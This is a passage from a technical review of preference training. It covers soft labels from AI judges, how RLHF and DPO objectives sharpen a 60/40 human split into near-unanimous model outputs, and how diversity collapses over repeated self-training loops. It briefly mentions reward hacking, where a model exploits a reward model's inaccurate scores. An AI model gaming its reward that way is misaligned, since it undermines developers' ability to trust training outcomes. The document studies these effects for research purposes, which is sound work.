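Sampling only adds noise to the updates. The added variance is again the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is zero for a unanimous item and 0.48 for a 60/40 one. The most divided items therefore produce the noisiest updates.

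The noise averages out only if the model receives many draws. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled label for five epochs instead of one, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546. It reached 0.605 at ten epochs and 0.669 at fifty. Training lasted 200 epochs, so keeping each label for fifty gave the classifier only four draws per image. A preference dataset that stores one sampled verdict per comparison provides only one draw. A developer who has the judge's probabilities can avoid this with almost no extra computation by drawing a new label in each epoch.

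With only a few human votes per image, sampled labels did slightly better than soft ones. At five votes, the loss was 0.560 with sampled labels and 0.586 with soft labels. That comparison used five runs, too few to show a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

Political argument is closer to the cases that matter here than photographs of animals and vehicles, which are more likely to be ambiguous than contested. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained two models to find enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and a majority vote tended to label them "none". The model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on majority votes. But the two models also had different training objectives,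 so the soft labels may not explain the whole difference.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) explains the usual benefits of soft labels, including better calibration. A classifier produces a probability for each label, and the share of annotators who chose that label is a better estimate of the probability than one person's vote. If this explanation is right, an AI judge's soft labels should bring the same benefits only when the judge is calibrated to people.

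### The mean and mode of a judge's scores

An AI judge that grades responses on a scale produces a probability for every score, but many systems record only the most probable score, the *mode*. Wang and colleagues compared the mode with the *mean*, the average score weighted by probability. They tested four judges in three formats, with and without an explanation, on five sets of responses. The mean agreed with people more often than the mode did in 92 of the 120 comparisons. They also found that explanations narrow a judge's distribution.

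The difference was largest for weaker judges. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response separately without an explanation, switching from mode to mean raised its accuracy on the RewardBench test from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o improved from 84.0% to 88.0%. Much of the gain came from ties, where the most probable scores for the two responses were equal. On a nine-point scale, this happened on 35% of pairs for Llama and 17% for GPT-4o. In those pairs, people preferred the response with the higher mean about 70% of the time.

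These results measure how well a judge picks a winner. They show little about minority judgments, because RewardBench gives one correct answer per pair and the accuracy test on the other dataset, MT-Bench, used only the 1,132 pairs on which people were unanimous. A separate test included the 682 pairs that divided people and compared each judge's estimate with the average of the human votes. The mean again did better, reducing GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. No model was trained on the judges' scores, so this result shows that the mean contains useful information but not that training would preserve it.

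Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that a single discrete score can hide real differences between a judge's assessments. Suppose a judge gives the blunt response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the cautious response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the responses tie on that measure, but their mean scores are 4.4 and 3.2.

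Their method, also called TrustJudge, has the judge score on a finer scale and takes the mean. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this method and a related one for comparisons reduced how often scores contradicted direct comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89%. The rate of comparisons that contradicted one another, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

The proof shows that distributions with the same mode can have different means, but different distributions can also share a mean. A response that certainly deserves a 3 and one whose probability is split evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3, though only the second would suggest disagreement. This problem disappears when the judge chooses between two responses, because a single probability then describes the whole distribution. In that format, however, TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both presentation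 orders and returns the most probable outcome, which is more consistent but still an argmax label.

### Soft labels in AI feedback

The first AI-feedback systems already used soft labels. Bai and colleagues found that, when the feedback model in Constitutional AI chose without writing an explanation, using its probabilities as labels gave "much better results" than hard labels, though they gave no figures for the difference. They suspected that the probabilities worked better because they were fairly well calibrated. They checked calibration on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that had a preferred answer, so the check doesn't show that 60% of people would choose a response to which the model gave a 60% probability.

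When Bai and colleagues had their feedback model write out its reasoning before labeling, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and a model trained on them gave more extreme responses. To counter this, they *clamped* the probabilities rather than sampling several explanations for each label. Clamping replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

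Clamping guards against overconfidence by weakening each label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99/1 label corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6, and a 60/40 label to a gap of only 0.41. But clamping does not recover the judge's original uncertainty. If every explanation favors the blunt response, the clamped label is 60/40. If 60% of explanations favor the blunt response and 40% the cautious one, the clamped labels average 52/48 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Clamping makes the settled question look divided and the divided question look almost tied, so the labels are a poor record of how many people would disagree.

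Lee and colleagues also trained their reward model on soft labels, because a distribution carries more information than a single verdict. They took the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2", repeated the comparison with the responses swapped, and averaged the results. Averaging corrects for a judge's bias toward one position, but it can also create false disagreement. A judge that gave 90% to whichever response came first would produce a 50/50 label on every pair.

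When Lee and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people, they first rounded its labels, so 60/40 became 100/0. For summaries, they tested only comparisons on which the human annotator had been highly confident. Their training method kept the judge's probabilities, but their test could not show whether those probabilities matched human disagreement. Both this study and Constitutional AI trained a reward model on one set of AI labels, so neither shows what soft labels do over repeated rounds.

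Hard labels remain in use. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* used the judge's consistent verdicts directly in DPO, labeling one response in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected" without recording how close the comparison was.

DPO can also use soft labels. According to *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), an AI judge can supply them through repeated verdicts, a stated preference score or answer probabilities. If a judge favors one answer 60% of the time, that answer's share of ten verdicts would have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Reading the answer probabilities avoids this sampling error, but if the judge writes an explanation first, they might be 99/1 instead of 60/40.

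Training methods also differ in how they use soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO, which mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the reverse label. On a 60/40 pair, the mixed loss is lowest when the model's implied preference is also 60/40. The paper's own method shrinks the update as the label approaches an even split, so a 95/5 label has almost its full effect and a 55/45 label has very little. This avoids pushing the model hard on nearly even pairs, but it also does little to correct a preference the model already has. If the model began at 95/5 on the cancer question, conservative DPO would pull it back toward the annotators' split much more strongly than the paper's method would.

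Some methods use a soft label to estimate whether a verdict is wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) replaces hard preference labels with estimated confidences, building on earlier techniques that jointly infer the true label and each annotator's reliability. This is useful when annotators make mistakes, but on a contested item the method could treat a consistent minority as unreliable and give their judgment less weight in the soft label than their share of the votes.

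## How preference training narrows the next model

A soft label can record a 60/40 split in favor of a blunt answer, and a reward model can learn that split exactly, but a language model trained on the resulting reward may still give the blunt answer 98% of the time. The minority preference is lost in the final training step, when developers push the model toward high-scoring responses.

### The training objective and its optimum

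Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share p of annotators for the blunt response gives a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), or 0.41 at 60/40. Developers then adjust the language model to maximize

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The *reference model* is usually the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. It is the average of ln(trained probability / reference probability) over the responses the trained model writes. The number β sets how heavily that movement counts against the score.

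Without the penalty, even a tiny majority would determine the model's response every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which 51% of annotators prefer one response. That response scores only slightly higher, but a model maximizes its average score by always giving it.

To find the optimum with the penalty, suppose the trained model gives the blunt response with probability q and the cautious one with probability 1 − q, while the reference gives the blunt one with probability q₀. The objective is

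q × r_blunt + (1 − q) × r_cautious − β × [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

(r_blunt − r_cautious) − β × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))] = 0

Substituting ln(p/(1 − p)) for the score gap and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general version, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β).

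If the reference is even and β is 0.1, the annotators' odds of 1.5 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the blunt response gets 98.3%. The table shows the blunt share for other splits, again with an even reference:

| Annotators who prefer "blunt" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

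RLHF and DPO both usually use small values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

DPO has the same optimum. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, DPO fits an *implicit reward*, which is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of a response and the reference model's. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either response, a 60/40 preference for the blunt response has a large effect. DPO fits labels that faithfully record that preference best when the trained model writes the blunt response 98.3% of the time.

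The formula depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. It also describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and developers often stop earlier. But real training can narrow a model more than the formula predicts. At the optimum, two responses with equal scores keep the same ratio they had in the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple models that chose each token from the previous one alone, with β at 0.02. The share of valid outputs rose to 99.6%, but entropy fell close to zero. Other models of the same kind could get much closer to the intended distribution than the trained models did.

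*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every response the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero, and counts this as avoiding collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak. With an 80/20 preference split and β = 0.1, the minority response appears about once in a million.

### When the trained model becomes the next reference

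Each round of iterative DPO uses a reference model. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), this is typically the model from the previous round, so any bias in that model passes into the next round's objective.

This choice makes the rewards add up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) shows that several such rounds have the same optimum as training the original model once on the sum of all the rewards. If the annotators' split stays at 60/40, each round multiplies the odds of the blunt response by 1.5^(1/β). Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.05, which gives the blunt response a probability of 99.97%.

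Setting β = 1 reproduces the annotators' split in the first round but still leads to a steady loss if the reference changes. The table gives the blunt share at β = 1, starting from an even reference. In the last column, annotators label only the first round. After that, each model labels the next round, and its labels split in the same proportions as its responses.

| Round | Fixed reference, annotators' labels | New reference each round, annotators' labels | New reference each round, last model's labels |
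|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |

The middle column is the most surprising. The annotators label again every round and the labels record their split perfectly, but this can't stabilize the loop because each round counts the same majority again. When the models also supply the labels, the log-odds double every round from the second on.

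Developers have a practical reason to change the reference anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with dividing β by the round number. The two methods have the same optimum if every round converges, but resetting worked better, probably because it kept the model close to responses that the reward model could score accurately.

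### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Its causes include a small β and a lopsided reference model. If the reference model never gives the cautious response, no reward can make the trained model give it.

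The reference skews the result even when it already matches people's preferences. If the reference and the annotators both split 60/40, the trained model favors the majority choice 69% of the time at β = 1 and 98.9% at β = 0.1. A larger β would keep the model closer to 60/40 here, but only because it would learn very little from the annotators. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family does not remove the reference's influence.

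Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward causes it and that the penalty only counteracts it. For small β, the formula supports the second account, since removing the penalty would raise the blunt response from 98.3% to 100%. But the formula also shows that the penalty is a poor safeguard, because it pulls the model toward the reference and not toward the annotators' split. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that this form of KL penalizes a model for writing what the reference would rarely write, but not for dropping responses that the reference would have given.

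To see how lopsided real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, and compared the responses' probabilities under the reference model. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length causes this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the response grows.

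If they are right, the lopsidedness may have little to do with opinions. A long cautious response could be far less probable than a short one that gives the same advice. Finding out whether a model leans toward caution would require adding up the probabilities of all the cautious wordings, which the experiment did not do. The experiment is good evidence that the reference dominates comparisons between individual texts, but weaker evidence that it eliminates viewpoints.

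The experiment also does not show whose preferences are lost. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, credit Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups. Xiao and colleagues did not divide the annotators into groups, so that claim needs other evidence.

### Preference matching

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the entropy of the model's responses:

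average score + entropy

For two responses, the derivative is zero when

(r_blunt − r_cautious) − ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0

so q/(1 − q) equals p/(1 − p), and the model gives the blunt response exactly 60% of the time. The reference has dropped out. Xiao and colleagues worked backward to this bonus. They wrote down the condition that any penalty or bonus must meet for the optimum to match the reward model's split, which gave them a differential equation. Its only solution is −ln(probability of the response), plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The weight on the entropy must also be exactly one, so developers can't tune it without losing the match.

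In practice, the reference model kept the trained model writing readable text. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the pure objective, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. One response from the Llama model repeated the word "thank" over and over.

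Their workable version, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. To evaluate it, they took two responses from the trained model and measured the KL divergence between how that model and the reward model split probability between them, where zero is a perfect match. At β = 1, conditional matching lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT, using the best threshold for each.

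These are clear improvements, but a large gap remains. A model would score 1.57 on a pair if it always chose a response that the reward model gave only a 21% share. The paper's larger headline figure for OPT, a 41% reduction, comes from β = 0.1. The researchers divide the scores by β before comparing them, so at that setting the target for a 60/40 item would be about 98/2.

Matching the reward model did not make the responses more varied. For Llama at β = 1, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF, and the average response was 254 tokens long instead of 108. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model's output on responses that pass it. The standard models had barely moved from their reference models, with a divergence of 0.01 for Llama, so the experiment mainly tested the influence of the reference model, not the sharpening that a small β causes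 over a full training run.

### Separating the two roles of β

Slocum and colleagues start from an identity:

−KL(trained ‖ reference) = entropy of the trained model + average ln(reference probability)

The first term on the right rewards variety, and the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Standard training weights both by β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the annotators also lowers the reward for variety.

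Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, uses a separate weight α for entropy and keeps β for the pull toward the reference. For two responses, the optimum becomes

q/(1 − q) = (q₀/(1 − q₀))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is the standard formula. When α is 1, the annotators' odds enter unchanged, and a small β leaves only a weak trace of the reference. Here is the blunt share that each objective would give a 60/40 item:

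| Reference's blunt share | Standard, β = 1 | Standard, β = 0.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 65% | 60% |

The researchers tested the method on Mistral 7B, with β fixed at 0.1 and a range of values for α. They compared it with the usual way to get more variety, training with DPO and then raising the sampling temperature. Their method gave a better tradeoff in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. For one of the diversity measures, GPT-4o mini rated how much four responses to the same prompt disagreed, which is close to measuring the loss of differing judgments.

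Sampling temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, including tokens in the middle of a word. Raising α in Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses without changing their ranking. At high settings, DPO with temperature produced mostly nonsense, while Soft Preference Learning lost quality but stayed readable.

The best results came from values of α between 0.1 and 1, rather than at 1, where the method would represent people proportionally. The experiment shows that developers can recover a good deal of variety with a modest loss of quality, but it doesn't show that they can get fully proportional responses without giving up quality.

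Raising β in the standard objective is a worse tradeoff. In an experiment on mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a larger β, still only 0.04, delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy because the model stayed too close to its starting point.

Other objectives change the reward itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This suits tasks where zero reward means failure, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero because only the gap between them matters. Scores of 1.41 and 1 describe the same annotators as scores of 10.41 and 10, yet the first pair would give the blunt response a probability of 58% and the second 51%. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead trains the model to match a target distribution over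 a group of sampled responses, aiming to cover every good solution to a reasoning problem.

### Choosing rarer responses for training

Developers can also keep the training objective and change the preference pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model. Standard DPO would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, selects a group of high scorers and a group of low scorers, then marks the rarest high scorer "chosen" and the most common low scorer "rejected". They measure rarity by the model's own probability, by word frequency or by asking another language model.

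Their simplest test asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The untrained model called more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the share of names, cities and occupations that were unique among the valid outputs:

| Training | Unique attributes, average | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
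| None beyond the released model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO (word frequency) | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO (word frequency) | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In *online* training, the model generates new responses at every step and learns from them. Online DPO produced much less diverse outputs than ordinary DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the training data narrowing along with the model. The reward came from a program that checked only the format, so the narrowing can't have come from a preference for certain names. The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because fewer than half of the outputs were valid and a smaller sample has fewer repeats.

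The method also worked when responses differed in quality. When prompted for five keywords for a story, a DivPO model gave answers that were 74.6% more diverse than a DPO model's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower.

DivPO would help the cautious answer on the cancer question if the reward model scored both answers highly and the cautious one was less common. But DivPO is designed to make all good responses about equally likely, not to match the share of people who prefer each one. It would treat an answer that 40% of annotators favor the same as one that 2% favor, as long as both scored above the threshold. If the reward model scored the cautious answer low, DivPO could use it as the rejected response.

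### From narrow responses to narrow verdicts

A model that nearly always writes the blunt answer might pick it less often when judging. Writing depends on the probability of the response, while judging depends on the probability of a label such as "A" after the model has read both responses. In Constitutional AI, a separate feedback model supplied the labels, so narrowing in the assistant could not change them. Self-rewarding training and DeepSeek-V4 use the same weights for writing and judging.

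A model's responses can also narrow the labels indirectly, even when an outside judge supplies them. If the model gives the blunt answer 98.3% of the time, four candidate responses are all blunt in 93% of cases, compared with 13% when the model splits 60/40. When all four are blunt, a judge that prefers the cautious answer cannot choose it. The online DPO result shows this kind of feedback, although with names and cities instead of viewpoints.

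Some methods reach a verdict by counting the model's own responses. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training in which a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer. On a contested item, that most common answer would be an argmax label. The paper proves that the model can avoid collapsing onto one answer if the reward affects only the reasoning, not the answer itself, but the method is for questions that have a correct answer.

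The closest evidence on judges that choose between two responses comes from Slocum and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, in which the model answered with a single letter, much as a judge does. After DPO on general chat preferences, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well on both a test of common misconceptions and a test of academic knowledge. Training with a higher α made the match better than the starting model's, with similar accuracy. Preference training on long responses can therefore make one-letter answers overconfident. But the questions had right answers, so the tests don't show how well verdicts reflect divided opinion.

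Preference training may narrow a model's verdicts less than its responses, because the weights can retain a split that the responses no longer show. In the DPO example, the trained model writes the blunt response about 58 times as often as the cautious one, yet its implicit reward still predicts the annotators' 60/40 split, because 0.1 × ln 58 is 0.41. A developer who kept the reference model and knew β could recover the original split from the two models' probabilities. The trained model might not reveal that split when asked for a verdict, however, and Xiao, Slocum, Lanchantin and their colleagues did not use their trained models as judges. A direct test would have a model label the same contested pairs before and after preference training, then compare the change in its verdicts with the change in its responses.

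Until someone runs that test, the last column of the table on changing references is best read as a worst case for β = 1, where verdicts narrow exactly as fast as responses.

### Should a model give its best answer?

Someone who asks the cancer question once gets one response and can reasonably want the best one. If that person is a random member of the annotators' population, a model that is always blunt gives the response they prefer 60% of the time, while a model that samples 60/40 does so 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). By this measure, proportional sampling is worse for the average user.

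The experiments partly support this view. On easy and medium mathematics problems, standard DPO did better than the more diverse models that Slocum and colleagues trained, and the diverse models were also worse when they had only one attempt. Some of the disagreement in preference data is also error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used for chat, and they cite work that considers much of this random noise. When disagreement is noise, sharpening acts like a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues limit their own method accordingly, asking for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

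Diverse outputs are more useful when people sample a model many times. Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each problem. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and it can't learn this from a model that always names the favorite.

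The objection mostly does not apply to relabeling. "Blunt" is the best single verdict on a 60/40 item, but a judge that gives it every time produces argmax labels. Developers could accept the argument for the deployed assistant and still use a less sharpened model to write and label candidate responses. They can easily sharpen the output at the end by sampling at a low temperature, which favors the model's most probable answers. Undoing sharpening is much harder, because raising the temperature enough to bring back rare answers can turn the text into nonsense.

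## Diversity measured over several generations

Several research groups have repeated a training loop many times and tracked how varied its output remained. The loops differ mainly in the source of their labels, which may be a majority vote among the model's own answers, an answer key, or a classifier that stands in for people picking the outputs they like. None of these experiments relabels contested preferences over several generations and compares each generation with a human reference distribution. Most use mathematics, where researchers can use an answer key to check whether a loop has converged on the right answer.

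### Majority votes in mathematics

In *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), a model answers each question many times and trains on its most common answer, which is the kind of self-made argmax label described earlier. The updated model then produces the next set of answers.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. The models went through each set 40 to 240 times and answered each question 32 times per pass. No labels came from people or an answer key.

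The clearest collapse came on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Over 240 passes, the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers that matched the most common one rose steadily toward 100%, although nearly all the labels were wrong throughout. Accuracy ended at zero, but it had started at only 0.8%, or about 8 correct answers in 960, so the rise in agreement on wrong answers is the more important result.

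Plain majority voting did improve on the starting model in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Of the other seven runs, three collapsed and four ended with lower accuracy. A weak start doesn't explain all of these failures. On a set of university-level mathematics questions, the same Qwen model fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, and a Llama model that started at 43.5% collapsed.

The successful runs probably lost variety too. Each AIME accuracy score averages 960 answers, 32 for each of 30 problems, so it could take almost any value. Yet five of the eight final scores from majority-vote runs that didn't collapse match exact thirtieths to the one decimal place reported, such as 3.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%, while none of the ten starting scores does. A model scores an exact thirtieth if it gets each problem right every time or never. This pattern would be very unlikely by chance, and it suggests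 that accuracy improved as the model settled on a fixed answer to each problem it could solve.

Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or the sample may miss that answer by chance. With two possible answers, if the model gives one of them with probability p, the chance that a majority of m samples favors the less probable answer is at most

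e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

More samples reduce the second kind of error but can't correct the first. Wang and colleagues tested 16, 32 and 64 samples and found that both the labels and the improvement were steadier with more samples.

On a contested item, taking the majority of more verdicts makes the minority answer less likely to become the label. If a judge splits the cancer question 60/40 and the developer takes the majority of 32 verdicts, the minority answer, "cautious", becomes the label about 13% of the time, counting ties as half. With 64 verdicts, that falls to about 5%. These labels are one of the few ways the minority answer can still enter the training data.

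Wang and colleagues also propose a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it also collapsed on AIME 2025 with the small Qwen model. On the cancer question, the cautious answer would probably still lose ground under this method, but more slowly.

When all 32 answers to a question agree, there is no rejected response to pair with a chosen one, so the question temporarily drops out of training. A second part of the method saves these unanimous responses and trains the model on them again if a later vote favors a different answer. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set from 56.3% to 58.4%. On a contested question, the same step would pull the model back toward whichever verdict first became unanimous.

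Still, an answer that starts in the minority doesn't always disappear. Wang and colleagues recorded which MATH-500 problems each of two models solved by majority vote before training. After training, the Llama model solved about 90% of the problems it had first solved, so it lost some correct majorities. Both models also solved some problems that their first majority had got wrong, possibly because they learned from related problems. Labels on one question can therefore change the majority on another, as also happens when a model pools similar items.

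### Checking the vote with a program

When a question has a checkable answer, outside evidence can keep a correct minority answer from being outvoted. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the majority answer was wrong far more often on harder questions. They trained for 10 to 80 episodes, depending on the problem set, and drew 64 responses to each question.

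In their remedy, a second model turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response counts as five votes instead of one. Eleven verified correct responses could then outvote 53 unverified wrong ones, 55 votes to 53. If the check works, a correct answer needs only slightly more than a sixth of the responses to become the label.

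The check changed the label on 12.87% of questions in MATH-500, 10.75% in a set of AMC competition problems and 5.40% in AIME 2024. It changed the smallest share of labels on AIME 2024, the hardest set, where wrong majorities were most common, so these figures do not show how often the majority was wrong. Correct responses to the AIME problems may be too rare to win even with five votes each.

The method improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. A small mathematics model scored 7.7% on AIME 2024 before training, 15.8% after training with plain majority voting, and 20.8% after training with the method. Most of the benefit remained when the model being trained also wrote the checking programs, except in that small mathematics model, so the check did not depend entirely on another model's knowledge. But performance got worse when Liao and colleagues let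 the model run programs while answering and kept the plain majority vote. They attribute this to programming errors affecting the vote.

The contrast was greatest on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while adding a logic solver to check the responses raised it to 78.5%.

No program can verify that the cautious response to the cancer question is correct, and both responses may be acceptable. Outside evidence would have to come from people and show how many prefer each response, because extra votes for a single "verified" verdict would replace one argmax label with another.

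### Six rounds with an answer key

Variety can fall even when every label is correct. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for six rounds on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. In each round, it sampled 10 or 50 solutions per problem from the latest model, sorted them into correct and incorrect with an answer key, and trained on up to five pairs per problem with DPO, using the previous model as the reference.

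The standard loop improved accuracy by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 points on MATH, but diversity fell steadily. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in 50 attempts stayed about the same. Qin and colleagues infer that training mostly made the model more likely to give correct solutions it could already produce.

The first main measure of diversity counts distinct sequences of one to five words. The second uses a separate language model to represent each solution as a vector, then measures how different the solutions' meanings are. Correct solutions to a problem share the same final answer, so these measures reflect differences in wording and method, not in the answer.

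Easy problems lost more diversity than hard ones. The diversity of correct solutions fell by 43.8% on problems the model initially solved in at least 80% of attempts, and by 19.7% on problems it solved in fewer than 20%. The diversity of incorrect solutions fell by 53.4% and 25.0%, respectively. If preferences followed the same pattern, rare views on nearly settled questions would be at greater risk than either view on an evenly split question. The comparison is loose, though, because different ways to solve a problem are not the same as different opinions.

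Drawing more solutions per round also made the standard loop less diverse. To counter this, Qin and colleagues tried keeping solutions from all earlier rounds, selecting the most varied solutions for training, and doing both. These results are for GSM8K with 50 solutions per problem, at each method's best round, and the diversity figures cover only correct solutions.

| Method | Word-sequence diversity | Meaning diversity | Accuracy, one attempt | At least one correct in 50 |
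|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| Keep earlier rounds | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| Select varied solutions | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| Both | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

Selecting varied solutions did the most to preserve diversity. Keeping old solutions without this selection helped here but slightly reduced diversity on MATH with 10 solutions per problem. Two other versions both used selection. One drew 10 solutions per problem in each round and kept them all, for a total of 60. The other drew 10 in the first round, 20 in the second and so on, for a total of 210, but used only the latest model's solutions each time. The first version remained more diverse, so with selection, the old solutions provided a benefit that extra new ones did not.

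That result supports keeping old data instead of repeatedly generating more with the latest model. The equivalent in a relabeling loop would be keeping the original annotators' labels, since a later judge may no longer produce the minority verdict often enough for extra samples to recover it.

Selecting only for variety lowered accuracy, so Qin and colleagues first removed extreme outliers. An outlier in mathematics is often a botched solution, but an outlier among answers to the cancer question could be the only answer that reflects a small community's view of how to discuss death.

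### Training on the outputs people pick

Some loops use people's choices instead of requested labels. The image service Midjourney shows a user four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each new model trains only on such picks.

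They assume that every candidate has a score r and that a user picks it with a probability proportional to e^r. When users choose from very many candidates, the next model's probability for an output x is

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

After t rounds, the resulting model is the optimum of the standard training objective with β = 1/t and the first model as the reference. If the first model gives blunt and cautious answers equally often and the score gap matches a 60/40 preference for blunt answers, the blunt share reaches 88% after five rounds. The share is the same when developers use annotators' labels at β = 1 and update the reference every round.

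When users can choose between a blunt answer and another kind, they pick the blunt one more often, and the next model then offers more blunt answers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's score, keeps rising as long as outputs differ in score. Both kinds of answer can survive if users prefer them exactly equally, but a 51/49 preference eventually eliminates the less preferred kind. With many candidates, a 51/49 preference would take 74 rounds to produce a 95/5 split.

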